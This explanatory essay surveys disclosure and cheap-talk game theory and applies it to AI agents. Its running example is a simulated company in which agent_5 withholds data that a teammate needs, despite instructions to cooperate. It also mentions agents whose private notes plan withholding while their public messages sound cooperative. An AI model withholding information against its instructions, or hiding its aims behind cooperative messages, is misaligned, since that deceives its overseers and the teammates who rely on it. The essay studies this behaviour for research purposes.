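# Do AI agents withhold information when revealing it costs nothing? Experiments and game-theoretic benchmarks

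## What it means for revealing information to cost nothing

AI agents are language models that take actions and send messages over several steps towards a stated goal. Developers increasingly run them in teams, where one agent often holds a fact that another needs. Economists have studied this situation among people since the early 1980s, mostly when the two sides want different things. The case where the holder has nothing to lose by sharing the fact is less simple than it looks, because "nothing to lose" can mean several things.

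In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) simulate a company whose agents combine pieces of data into reports. They print an example of what one agent, agent_4, sees partway through. Agent_4 needs the market data for Region 5, and a public directory lists agent_5 as a holder. Agent_4 has asked agent_5 for the data three times and has already sent agent_5 a piece that it wanted. By round 12 of 20, agent_4 still has not received the data and has written in its private notes that agent_5 "won't respond anymore". Sending the data carries no fee, agent_5 would keep its own copy, and agent_5's revenue depends only on the tasks it completes itself.

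### Senders, receivers and equilibrium

Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has standard terms for such cases. Agent_5 is the *sender*, the party with *private information*, meaning something relevant that the other party does not know. Agent_4 is the *receiver*, the party that acts on what it hears. A *payoff* is a number for how well an outcome suits a party, which in the simulated company is revenue in dollars. A *strategy* is a complete plan, so a sender's strategy specifies what it would say for any information it might have, not only the information it actually has.

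An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies and beliefs in which no party gains by changing its own strategy and the beliefs fit the strategies. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives an example in which the Rayco Corporation wants to hire Sally for either a demanding or an undemanding job. Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and Rayco thinks the two equally likely. Both want her in the demanding job if her ability is high and in the undemanding one if it is low. It is an equilibrium for Sally to state her ability truthfully and for Rayco to believe her. Sally would gain nothing by lying, because a lie would put her in a job she dislikes. Rayco would gain nothing by ignoring her, and it is right to believe her because she tells the truth.

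The same game has another equilibrium, in which Rayco ignores everything Sally says, so she loses nothing by keeping quiet. An equilibrium is a consistent pattern of behaviour, and a game can have several. Predicting what the parties will do therefore requires a further argument about which pattern they will settle on.

### A free message can still change the sender's payoff

Speaking is free for Sally in the sense that it has no direct effect on her payoff. It still affects her payoff indirectly, because Rayco acts on what she says. Farrell and Rabin think that people who dismiss free talk as worthless overlook this indirect effect, which can go in any direction.

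The numbers in the table below come from their examples. The last row is from a different game, in which Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. Rayco can hire her for one specific task, or as a better-paid manager who picks the task herself. Once she has told Rayco which task is worth doing, Rayco has no reason to pay for a manager.

| What Sally knows | Sally's payoff if she says nothing | Sally's payoff if she tells the truth | Rayco's payoff if she says nothing | Rayco's payoff if she tells the truth |
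|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her ability is high | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Her ability is low | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Which task is worth doing | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The figures for silence assume that Rayco learns nothing from it and still considers the two possibilities equally likely. In the hiring game, Rayco's best choice is then to offer the undemanding job, which gives it 1.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for the demanding one. In the task game, its best choice is to hire a manager, which gives it a certain 3, compared with an average of 1.5 for the alternative.

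A high-ability Sally gains two units by speaking. A Sally who knows the right task loses one, so her silence needs no special explanation even though speaking is free. The low-ability Sally gets the same payoff whether she reveals or not. The assumption about silence matters a lot here, because a receiver who expects good news to be announced will read silence as bad news. Under some conditions, that reasoning forces nearly everyone to speak, which economists call unraveling.

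### Three meanings of "costless"

In the plainest sense, revealing information costs nothing when there is no fee for sending it. In the simulated company, agents may send as many messages as they like, and a sender keeps any data it shares. By contrast, *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies a game called MixTalk, in which one language model tries to persuade another and is charged for every attribute it explicitly states. The charge represents the effort of collecting and presenting documents. A MixTalk sender that leaves something out avoids that charge, so its silence has an obvious motive that agent_5's lacks.

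Even when sending a message is free, the sender can be worse off once others have the information. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with John Harrison, the eighteenth-century clockmaker whose marine chronometer solved the problem of finding longitude at sea. Harrison had to show officials the clock to claim the reward, but once they had seen it, they had little reason to pay. By the paper's account, he waited forty years.

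In their model, suppose an invention is worth 80 with a buyer's investment and 40 if the inventor develops it alone. If the inventor explains it in full, the buyer can use it without paying, which leaves the buyer with 80 and the inventor with nothing. The inventor expects this, so says nothing and settles for 40. Explaining the invention would have been free in the sense of the previous paragraph, but the inventor would have lost the 40 from developing it alone.

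Sometimes revealing information can harm an agent early in a game but not at its last turn. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), AI agents trade shares that pay 1 if the answer to a question is yes and 0 if it is no. Each agent receives a private signal about the answer. An agent that announces its signal early lets the others move the price before its next turn. At its last turn this no longer matters, because its shares will pay out according to the true answer whatever the others do to the price afterwards. With three agents taking turns over six rounds, the first agent has its last turn in round 4.

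In other cases, the danger is removed deliberately. Stephenson and colleagues propose that the inventor and buyer each send an AI agent to discuss the invention inside a *trusted execution environment*, a part of a computer chip that outsiders can neither read nor tamper with. If the agents agree, the buyer receives the invention and the inventor receives the payment. If they don't, the program deletes everything they said. With the numbers above, the two sides split the gain of 40 equally, leaving the inventor with 60 and the buyer with 20. If the talks fail, the inventor still has the original 40. Full disclosure is therefore safe unless the secret is valuable enough to make breaking into the environment worthwhile.

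A guarantee of this kind only helps if the agent believes it. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) points out that a language model cannot inspect the machine it runs on and learns of the protection only through text in its prompt. An agent that doubts the text may reasonably withhold information even when disclosing it is safe.

*Costless revelation* means revealing information at no fee and with no loss to the sender's own payoff, now or later. The trader at his last turn and the low-ability Sally both meet that definition. Agent_5 probably does too, at least if we count only direct effects. Its revenue is a fixed sum for each task it submits, regardless of what it sends. But the agents remember who helped them, and agent_5 needs data from others, so refusing could hurt it later or give it something to bargain with.

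An agent that loses nothing by revealing information may also have no reason to reveal it. If agent_5 considers only its own revenue, it has no reason either to send the Region 5 data or to keep it. Its instructions, however, tell it to maximise the whole company's revenue and to cooperate with the other agents. If its payoff is instead the total revenue of all the agents, it has a reason to send the data, because doing so lets agent_4 finish a task. Yadav and colleagues call the difference between these two readings of the payoff the *instruction-utility gap*. Agent_5's silence is a failure to follow instructions on either reading, but it is a mistake by agent_5's own standard only if agent_5 is pursuing total revenue.

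### Withholding, delay, vagueness and lying

Suppose the Region 5 figure is 74. Agent_5 *withholds* the figure if it does not send it. It *delays* if it could send 74 in round 9 but waits until round 18. It is *vague* if it reports a figure between 60 and 90, and it *lies* if it reports 50.

Delaying a message looks the same as withholding it until the message arrives, and in a game with a last round, a long enough delay has the same effect. An agent can also withhold information while making only true statements. Mahmud and colleagues give the example of an insurance claim that reports the laboratory test and the diagnosis but omits the patient's risk factors.

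*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives a precise model of vagueness. The sender knows a number, divides the range of possible numbers into intervals, and in effect reports only which interval the number falls in. Every report is true, but the receiver still knows less than the sender.

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) defines lying by the literal meaning of a message. A sender lies when the message states a value other than the true one, and the size of the lie is the distance between the two values. The definition doesn't depend on whether the receiver believes the message, so a sender who exaggerates is lying even if everyone recognizes the exaggeration. Misleading the receiver by deliberately staying silent does not count as lying.

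A sender's options depend on whether the receiver can check the message, and Kartik divides most of the theoretical literature along this line. With a *verifiable message*, one that the receiver can check or that nobody can fake, the sender can stay silent but cannot lie successfully. The sender can say anything in *cheap talk*, where messages are free to send and nobody can check them, though being believed may still have consequences.

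Messages between AI agents are often cheap talk without looking like it. In an example from *PCM* (2026), a proposal for messages that carry their own proof, one agent asks another to refund $120 on an order. It adds that a person named Alice approved refunds up to $200, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from the right server. The second agent has no evidence for these claims beyond the message itself. A digital signature would establish who sent the message, but that doesn't help if the second agent doubts the sender. If the first agent attached a proof of Alice's approval that the second could check, that claim would become verifiable, while the others would remain cheap talk. Messages that mix verifiable claims with cheap talk are common in practice. MixTalk imitates them by giving the receiver a limited budget for checking some claims and no way to check others.

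### When withholding is strategic

Withholding is *strategic* if a change in what the sender stands to gain or lose would change whether it speaks. The inventor's silence is strategic, since he talks once the buyer can no longer take the idea for free. Mahmud and colleagues treat every omission by a sender as strategic, which is a reasonable assumption in a game where each claim costs money and the sender often wants the receiver to believe something false. The assumption does not carry over to agent_5, whose payoff is the same whether or not it speaks and so cannot explain its silence. Either agent_5 is pursuing something else, such as a lead over the other agents, or its silence has a cause that is not strategic.

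One possible cause is that Agent_5 misunderstood the rules. In the simulated company, writing "I'll send it right away" doesn't send anything. The agent has to issue a separate command that names the exact piece of data, its value and the recipient. To an observer, an agent that promises the data but forgets the command looks the same as one that refuses to share it.

It may also be overloaded. Each agent's prompt lists the holdings of all ten agents along with messages, notices, past actions and notes, and agent_4 itself misses things. Agent_2 also holds the Region 5 data, but agent_4 has never asked agent_2 for it, an oversight that hurts only agent_4 and is clearly not strategic. Agent_4 also hasn't answered agent_3's request for a piece that agent_4 holds.

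Agents may also withhold information out of habit, repeating a familiar pattern from their training text when the situation calls for a plan. Galanis considers this explanation for his traders. Or an agent may be playing a role. When agent_7 asked for some customer data, agent_4 asked what it could get in exchange, although no rule of the game calls for trade. A scene with a company, a revenue table and scarce data resembles a negotiation, and a model may act as a negotiator for that reason alone. Researchers can distinguish this from strategy by changing the stakes, since an agent that keeps haggling when it can gain nothing is following a script.

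### How a language model takes part in a game

A language model has no memory between calls, so in the experiment by Galanis a program writes a new prompt for each trader's turn. The prompt contains the rules, the trader's private signal, the history of trades and comments, the trader's current holdings and the objective. It also lists how far various trades would move the price, so that arithmetic errors are not mistaken for poor judgement. The model replies with a trade, a private justification and, in markets that allow it, a public comment. The program carries out the trade and shows the comment to everyone. It shows the private justification only to the same trader on later turns, which lets the trader carry a plan from one turn to the next.

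Yadav and colleagues use a similar arrangement. Their prompt states the shared goal, then lists the agent's tasks, its data, the directory, its messages and its earlier private thoughts. The model responds with any number of actions and a new private thought. The prompt also includes a table of every agent's individual revenue, with the agent's own line marked, which seems slightly at odds with the instruction to care only about the total.

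Neither experiment pays the model. A program computes the payoff and a prompt describes it, so the model can respond to the incentive only as the prompt presents it, and any tendencies from training also affect its response. A researcher can write a game in which sharing costs nothing, but the model may not interpret it that way. The private notes help somewhat in checking this, because they can show an agent planning to withhold something while its public messages sound cooperative. However, the model wrote those notes on request, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning may rationalise a choice without having determined it.

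## Theory: why senders who can prove their claims should disclose everything

Whether a sender can keep a fact to itself depends partly on what the receiver infers from its silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that if senders can prove what they know and want to look as good as possible, all of them disclose except perhaps the one with the worst news, and the receiver can infer that sender's news from its silence.

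Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked whether the law should require sellers to reveal facts about their products as well as forbid them to lie. Grossman argued that rational buyers would not assume a product was average when its seller said nothing about it. The usual case for such a law depends on buyers making that assumption, since it would let sellers pass off poor products as average by staying silent.

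### Unraveling with five quality levels

Suppose a product's quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, all equally likely. The seller knows the quality and can either prove it for free or say nothing. The buyer pays a price equal to the quality she expects, so a seller who proves a 4 gets 4. If no seller disclosed, the buyer would learn nothing from silence and would pay the average, which is 3. Sellers with a 4 or a 5 would then do better by disclosing. Once they disclose, only sellers with a 1, 2 or 3 remain silent and the price after silence falls to 2, so the seller with a 3 wants to disclose as well.

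| Qualities that stay silent | Price after silence | Who would gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

A buyer and a seller who can both follow this reasoning go straight to the last row without playing out the steps. In that row, the seller with a 1 gets 1 whether or not he discloses, so he is in the same position as the low-ability Sally.

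Finer gradations don't change the result. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford teaching slides by Smith, uses the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. If only those above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent ones average 2.9, so everyone above 2.9 should reveal too. The silent average then falls to 2.45, and repeating this reasoning brings it down towards 2.0.

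Grossman's general proof starts by supposing that two sellers whose products differ in quality make the same statement. The buyer couldn't tell them apart, so she would pay a price between the two products' values. The better seller would then get less than his product is worth, and he could get its full value by proving its exact quality. So in equilibrium, sellers with products of different quality can't make the same statement.

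The same reasoning shows that senders gain nothing by being vague. In Grossman's example, a seller of boxed apples may print any true label, and "at least six" is true of a box of seven. But a seller with seven apples would have printed "at least seven", so buyers conclude that "at least six" means exactly six. They also assume that a box with no label is empty.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product and earns more commission the more he sells. He can report or conceal each piece but cannot falsify any. In one equilibrium of this model, the buyer ignores every report, so the salesman reports nothing useful. Milgrom excluded it by requiring the buyer to act in her own interest after any report, which means she can't ignore proof of high quality. This requirement doesn't exclude the same equilibrium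 in cheap talk, where ignoring a claim that nobody can check may be sensible. In every equilibrium that remains in Milgrom's model, the salesman discloses everything relevant to the purchase. The buyer assumes that anything he withheld would have counted against the product, which Milgrom calls extreme skepticism.

### What the argument assumes

The result needs more than honest evidence. Between them, the two models rely on five conditions:

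- Evidence is free to send and free to check, and nobody can fake it. Grossman notes that a doctor can prove his class standing but can't prove that he is the best ulcer doctor in the world.
- The receiver knows that the sender has the evidence. Milgrom admits that his model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which is a lot to ask of a buyer.
- The receiver knows what the sender wants, and the sender always wants the receiver to think better of the product.
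- The receiver is skeptical, and the sender expects this.
- The receiver can respond to small differences in quality, as a buyer does when she names a price.

Full disclosure doesn't require repeated dealings. Grossman assumes that the buyer and seller will never meet again, because that is when the seller has the most to gain by misleading the buyer. The buyer doesn't need experience with past sellers either, since she works out what silence means from the seller's motives.

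The sender also doesn't need to be helpful or instructed to share. Sellers with a 2 or better disclose because it is profitable as well as free. Only the seller with a 1 has nothing to gain or lose by disclosing. He may disclose or stay silent, and the buyer learns his quality either way.

### When the sender may have no evidence

A seller may be silent because he has no information to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, wanted to explain why managers withhold information that would change their firm's share price but not its future earnings. Competitors can't exploit such information, so managers don't need to hide it from them. The explanation that later work took up is that investors are unsure whether the manager knows anything, and an ignorant manager can't prove his ignorance. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information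 Endowment of Managers*, developed this idea and found that it leads to partial disclosure, because managers with bad news can pass for managers with no news.

The size of the effect is easy to work out when quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Let p be the probability that the sender has evidence, and suppose that senders with evidence disclose only if quality is above some threshold t. Silence then comes from two groups. A sender with no evidence turns up with probability 1 − p and has an average quality of ½. A sender hiding bad news turns up with probability p × t and has an average quality of t/2. The receiver values silence at the average over both groups:

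value of silence = [(1 − p) × ½ + p × t × t/2] / [(1 − p) + p × t]

A sender exactly at the threshold must be indifferent between disclosing, which earns t, and staying silent. Setting the value of silence equal to t and multiplying out gives

p × t² + 2(1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

If p is 0.75, the square root is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.25/0.75, or one third. The receiver hears nothing half the time. Half of those silences come from senders with no evidence, and the other half from senders hiding a quality below one third.

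| Probability that the sender has evidence | Quality below which it hides the evidence | Share of silences that hide something |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 29% |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 90% |

Even if only one sender in a hundred lacks evidence, the worst 9% of informed senders can still benefit from withholding theirs. But the threshold below which senders withhold never rises above the average quality, so senders with above-average evidence should always disclose it, however unsure the receiver is that they have any.

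Smith points out that the model also fits a manager who has information but doesn't care about the share price, or who cares but can't convey the information credibly. The model only requires that some senders stay silent for reasons unrelated to the quality of their news. Receivers then can't distinguish them from senders who are withholding bad news.

Jung and Kwon also describe how investors could detect that a manager has been withholding information. Suppose investors learn bad news from another source and overestimate how bad it is. If the manager then produces evidence that things are less bad than they think, the manager probably had that evidence earlier.

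Sometimes the receiver knows that the sender has evidence but not how much. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, gives the example of a new hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to investors. The manager can drop the oldest weeks from the trading record. Investors don't know when trading began, so any record they see may leave out an earlier run of losses.

Managers in Jiang's equilibrium sometimes show early losses that they could have cut from their records. If every manager with a losing record showed nothing, investors would think so badly of an empty record that managers with only slight losses would do better to show them. An AI agent that reports some bad news may therefore still be reporting selectively.

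### When disclosure has a cost

Jovanovic (1982) and Verrecchia (1983) assumed that disclosing costs the sender a fixed amount, c, such as an auditor's fee or business lost when competitors read the report. If quality is still uniform between 0 and 1 and the receiver knows that the sender has the evidence, a sender at the threshold t earns t − c by disclosing and t/2, the average quality of everyone below the threshold, by staying silent. These payoffs are equal when t = 2c, so a cost of 0.1 keeps the lowest fifth of senders silent and a cost of 0.5 or more keeps everyone silent.

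In this model, senders would be better off on average if they could all promise never to disclose. The average price has to match the average quality, so disclosure can't raise it and only adds costs. If disclosure costs 0.1, four fifths of senders pay it, and senders lose 0.08 on average. But a sender with good news always has a reason to break the promise.

A fixed cost that everyone knows is a strong assumption. In *Random Disclosure Costs*, Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) let the cost vary from sender to sender and assume that only the sender knows it. Their model includes the previous two as special cases. It gives Verrecchia's threshold if the cost is the same for everyone, and Dye's result if the cost is either zero or infinite, because having no evidence is equivalent to facing an infinite cost of proving something.

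They find that full disclosure can still be an equilibrium if and only if the cost of disclosing never exceeds the value of what the sender discloses, where the worst possible value is zero. When everyone is expected to disclose, a sender who stays silent gets zero, so any sender whose value exceeds the cost prefers to disclose. A fixed cost of 0.1 fails this condition, because a sender with a product worth 0.05 would lose money by disclosing.

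A disclosure cost proportional to quality satisfies the condition. Suppose disclosure uses up 60% of the product's value. Full disclosure is an equilibrium, since a sender keeps 40% by disclosing and would get zero by staying silent. But total silence is also an equilibrium. If nobody discloses, a silent sender gets 0.5, and even the best sender would keep only 0.4 by disclosing. If the cost falls to 40% of the value, the best sender would keep 0.6 by disclosing, so silence unravels and full disclosure is the only equilibrium.

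When theory allows both full disclosure and an outcome with less disclosure, Bertomeu and colleagues argue that the second is more plausible. They reason that senders could propose a more favourable reading of silence, and that exactly the senders who benefit from this reading would then stay silent, making it correct.

They also applied the model to 19,060 yearly observations of companies that could choose whether to forecast their earnings. Many of the forecasts were bad news, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed threshold below which managers never volunteer news. The model fits the data only if the spread of disclosure costs is about six times that of the managers' own expectations. In about a third of cases the estimated cost is negative, so the manager gains by disclosing, whatever the effect on the share price. These costs are estimated rather than measured, and they include the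 effect of any motive that the model leaves out. Smith suggests two such motives, a reputation for openness and the fear of lawsuits.

### When the receiver has few choices

A buyer who can only accept or reject an offer doesn't respond to every improvement in her beliefs, as a buyer who can name any price does. In the example with five quality levels, say the price is fixed and the buyer accepts whenever she expects a quality of at least 2.5. If every seller stays silent, she expects 3 and buys. The seller with a 5 gains nothing by proving his quality, because she would buy from him anyway. His silence helps the sellers with a 1 or a 2, whose products she would refuse if she knew their quality.

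*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) studies this problem in general. It keeps Milgrom's other assumptions but gives the receiver a limited list of actions. In its main example, quality is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The buyer buys a product if she expects its quality to be at least ½, and adds an accessory if she expects at least ¾. If the seller earns 0.5 on the product alone and 1 on the two together, his average profit under full disclosure is 0.375.

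He can do better by stating only which of three groups his product belongs to. The middle group runs from 5/16 to 11/16 and averages exactly ½, so the buyer takes the product alone. The top group contains everything above 11/16, plus the poor products between ¼ and 5/16. It averages exactly ¾, so she takes both. Only the bottom group, products below ¼, goes unsold, and his average profit rises to 0.5625.

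No seller can gain by leaving his group. A seller with quality 0.68 is in the middle group, and proving 0.68 wouldn't persuade the buyer to add the accessory. A seller with quality 0.9 already sells both the product and the accessory. If the product alone earned 0.6, the seller would ideally extend the middle group to about 0.83. But sellers above 0.75 would then prove their quality and sell the accessory as well, so the group has to stop at 0.75.

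Full disclosure is still an equilibrium in such games, and it gives the sender the lowest average profit of any equilibrium. Shishkin and colleagues prove that every average profit between this minimum and the sender's best occurs in some equilibrium. Theory alone therefore doesn't predict how much a sender will reveal to a receiver with few choices.

### When the sender wants different things

Unraveling also requires a sender who always benefits when others think its news is better. Companies often don't, because competitors read what they tell investors. According to Smith, news of lower production costs pleases investors and discourages competitors, so disclosure unravels. But news of strong demand for a product that several companies sell can attract competitors as well as please investors, so companies tend to withhold some of it. In a model by Wagenhofer that Smith describes, a company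 may reveal only moderately good results, because very good ones would provoke a rival.

In 1990, Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura extended the unraveling argument to games in which several parties hold private facts, may prove them to each other, and then compete. The argument still holds if each party consistently gains when the others' beliefs about it shift in a particular direction. Two firms deciding how much to produce can meet this condition, because each wants the other to think its costs are low and therefore to produce less.

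Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet gave a broader condition for full disclosure in 2014. It requires that every group of senders who could make the same vague statement includes one that no other member would want to be mistaken for. If senders can also prove who they are, full disclosure is an equilibrium, because the receiver can attribute any vague statement to that sender and nobody then gains by being vague. In Grossman's model, that sender is a seller with the lowest quality in the group.

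The condition fails if the senders' preferences form a cycle. Suppose a job applicant is a designer, an engineer or a manager. The designer would like to pass for an engineer, the engineer for a manager, and the manager for a designer. No matter which of the three the employer takes a silent applicant to be, one of the other two gains by staying silent.

### When the receiver is not skeptical

Senders disclose bad news in these models only because silence would look worse. If the buyer in the five-level game always pays 3 after silence, the seller with a 1 gains 2 by saying nothing and the seller with a 2 gains 1, so withholding is their best reply to a credulous buyer. This case matters in practice because people in laboratory experiments are often less skeptical than the theory requires.

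A receiver may also be too busy to take in everything the sender could disclose. Milgrom considers a buyer who has time for only a few of the salesman's data points. In equilibrium the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one he reported. She isn't fooled, but she learns less than she would from the full set.

Receivers can even be skeptical of a sender who discloses good news. In *False Modesty*, receivers have some private information about the sender. Announcing good news can then make the sender look anxious to impress, and silence can be an equilibrium if the standard for the good news is easy to meet or people already expect the sender to be good. The model fits how academics decide whether to use the titles "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course syllabuses.

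### What silence by an AI sender would show

All of these senders care what the receiver believes. Agent_5 in the simulated company has no reason to care, at least if it considers only its own revenue, which is the same whether agent_4 thinks the Region 5 figure is high or low. So agent_4 can't treat agent_5's silence as bad news about the figure, and the unraveling argument gives agent_5 no reason to send the figure.

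If an AI sender does want to look good and all of the original conditions hold, staying silent at any level above the lowest is a mistake by the sender's own standard. The mistake is clearer at higher levels. An AI seller that stays silent with a 5 loses money whether the buyer is skeptical or credulous, whereas one with a 2 loses only if the buyer is skeptical, and it may have decided that she isn't. Silence at the top therefore suggests faulty reasoning or a failure to carry out the disclosure, such as the forgotten send command. Silence near the bottom could have the same causes, but it could also be deliberate concealment.

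Failures of this kind affect what other agents should do, because the receiver can't distinguish an agent that forgot to send its evidence from one that never had any. If a quarter of agents fail to send for reasons unrelated to quality, Dye's threshold is one third, and a self-interested agent should hide evidence of anything lower. The receiver then knows only that there is a 50% chance a silent agent is deliberately hiding bad news. A researcher can learn more by checking what each agent held, since silence fits the equilibrium if the agent held a 0.2 but not if it held a 0.8.

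When disclosure has a cost, as in MixTalk, a sender may omit evidence simply because disclosing it isn't worth the cost. Setting the cost to zero would show whether this was the reason, since any omissions that continued would need another explanation.

Many AI receivers make yes-or-no decisions. In the refund example from *PCM*, the second agent either pays the $120 or refuses. If it would pay without proof of Alice's approval, the first agent loses nothing by leaving the proof out, even if the proof is perfect. The omission is therefore not evidence of bad news or bad reasoning. Leaving out the proof is a mistake only if the second agent would have refused without it and paid with it.

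## Theory: what to expect when claims cannot be proved or the sender gains nothing

In the unraveling argument, sellers disclose because proof sets them apart from sellers with worse products, who could make the same claim if no proof were needed. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much a sender can still convey when nobody can check the message and the sender and receiver want similar but not identical things.

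### Why exact figures don't work

Suppose a branch manager knows how much money a project needs, while head office knows only that the amount is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000. The manager sends a free message that nobody can check, and head office then sets the budget. Head office wants the budget to equal the need, but the manager always wants $5,000 more.

Let t be the need and a the budget, both in units of $100,000, and let b be the manager's bias, here 1/20. The payoffs are

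head office: −(a − t)²

manager: −(a − t − b)²

so each side loses more the further the budget is from its ideal.

If head office believed exact figures, a manager who needed $40,000 would claim $45,000. Head office would learn to subtract $5,000, the manager would then claim $50,000, and so on. No code that reveals the exact need can last, because the manager would rather send the message for a need $5,000 higher.

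Broad categories reduce the temptation to exaggerate. If the manager can only call the need small, medium or large, head office's best reply is to grant the midpoint of the category. Overstating the need by one category then usually brings far more money than the manager wants.

The categories have to be the right width, though. A manager whose need falls exactly on a boundary must like the two neighbouring budgets equally, so his ideal, which is b above the boundary, has to lie halfway between them. If the lower category has width ℓ and the upper one width m, the two budgets are ℓ/2 below the boundary and m/2 above it. The point halfway between them is (m − ℓ)/4 above the boundary. Setting this equal to b gives

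m = ℓ + 4b

With b = 1/20, each category is 1/5 wider than the one below it. If there are three categories and the lowest has width x, then x + (x + 1/5) + (x + 2/5) = 1, so x = 2/15 and the cut-offs are 2/15 and 7/15. A fourth category is impossible because the extra widths alone would total 6/5.

| Number of categories | Cut-offs | Budgets | Head office's average loss | Manager's average loss |
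|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | $50,000 | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| 2 | $40,000 | $20,000 or $70,000 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| 3 | $13,333 and $46,667 | $6,667, $30,000 or $73,333 | 0.016 | 0.018 |

Each row is an equilibrium. In the last row, a manager who needs $50,000 wants $55,000. He says "large" and gets $73,333, which is $18,333 more than he wants, because saying "medium" would leave him $25,000 short.

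More generally, N categories are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. A bias of 0.01 allows at most seven categories, and a bias of 0.12 allows at most two. A bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, so the report conveys nothing. With no bias, the manager can report the exact need. Crawford and Sobel proved that equilibria of this kind exist for a much wider class of preferences. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in their proof, and the theorem still holds.

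The vagueness hurts the manager too. If he could commit in advance to reporting exact figures, his average loss would be only 0.0025, the square of his bias. But once he knows the need, he would rather exaggerate it, and head office knows this.

A manager who says "large" when he knows the figure is $60,000 is therefore withholding information, but he is also making his best reply. No equilibrium of this kind lets head office distinguish more than three levels of need, so reports that did would be surprising. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) found that language models given the sender's role reveal far more than the theory allows.

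### Why messages may convey nothing

The equilibrium with one category exists whatever the bias. Head office ignores the manager's messages, as Rayco does when it ignores Sally, and grants $50,000 every time. This is sensible if the messages are uninformative, and the manager then has no reason to make them informative. Economists call this *babbling*, a term that also covers saying nothing.

*Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* (2025) notes that economists' usual tests for discarding implausible equilibria can't eliminate any equilibrium in cheap talk. Kartik describes a test that can, called No Incentive to Separate. An equilibrium passes if the sender with the lowest value wouldn't want to reveal that value even if he could.

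In the budget example, a manager who needs nothing wants $5,000. If he proved his need, he would get $0, which is $5,000 less than he wants. Babbling gives him $50,000 and the two-category equilibrium gives him $20,000. Both are further from $5,000 than $0 is, so he would rather prove his need, and both equilibria fail the test. The three-category equilibrium passes because it gives him $6,667, only $1,667 more than he wants. The test has some connection to honesty, because equilibria that fail it can't be the limit of certain equilibria in games where lying carries a small penalty that shrinks to zero.

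If the manager only wanted as much money as possible, babbling would be the only equilibrium. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (Barton, 2024) explains that if two messages led to different budgets, such a sender would always choose the one that led to the higher budget. Grossman's sellers have the same motive, but they disclose everything because they can prove their claims.

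Kartik connects the two results by varying the cost of lying. At intermediate costs, almost every sender exaggerates and the receiver discounts their claims, so an honest sender would look worse than he is. If the conflict of interest is large and the sender can also be vague or silent without penalty, the outcome moves from babbling to full disclosure as the cost of lying rises from zero to prohibitive. An AI agent whose claims another agent can check only sometimes or with difficulty falls between these extremes.

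### When the sender has nothing at stake

Agent_5 holds the Region 5 figure in the simulated company. Unlike the manager, it gets the same direct payoff whether it shares the data, withholds it or sends a false value, as Yadav and colleagues point out.

All three are therefore best replies, and so is choosing among them at random. An observer who knows only that agent_5 is self-interested can't predict whether it will send the figure. To get a prediction, theorists add a *tie-breaking rule*, an assumption about what the sender does when several options give it the same payoff.

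One way to write such a rule is to give the sender a slight interest in how others do:

sender's payoff = own revenue + w × everyone else's revenue

If w is 0, the sender is indifferent. If w is 0.001, it sends the figure, because agent_4 can then earn more. If w is −0.001, it doesn't. An instruction to maximise the company's total revenue sets w to 1. When sharing costs the sender no money, a motive that would otherwise be too weak to matter can determine whether it shares. We therefore learn little about how cooperative an agent is from seeing it share at no cost, since an agent with w at 0.001 and one with w at 1 would both do so.

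### A slight preference for honesty

*Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2016) uses a rule called *truth-leaning*, under which the sender reveals the whole truth if revealing only part of it would bring the same reward. The paper also assumes a tiny probability that the sender reveals everything regardless of the reward.

In their example, a professor can show a dean evidence before the dean sets a salary equal to the professor's expected value. Of all professors, 50% have no evidence and are worth 60 on average, 25% have only bad evidence and are worth 30, 20% have only good evidence and are worth 102, and 5% have both kinds and are worth 42.

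In one equilibrium, every professor shows nothing and is paid the average value, 60. If a professor did show good evidence, the dean could suspect that he was also hiding bad evidence and pay him less than 60. Truth-leaning rules out this equilibrium because someone with only good evidence occasionally shows it by default. The dean then has to believe that a professor who shows good evidence isn't hiding bad evidence, and offer him 102, so professors who have good evidence want to show it.

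In the equilibrium that remains, professors with both kinds of evidence show only the good, and those with only bad evidence show nothing. Both groups gain by withholding, so a preference for honesty that only breaks ties doesn't affect them. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Action Evidence Games* (Jiang, 2020) shows that an equilibrium satisfying the rule may not exist when the receiver has a finite number of actions, such as approving or refusing.

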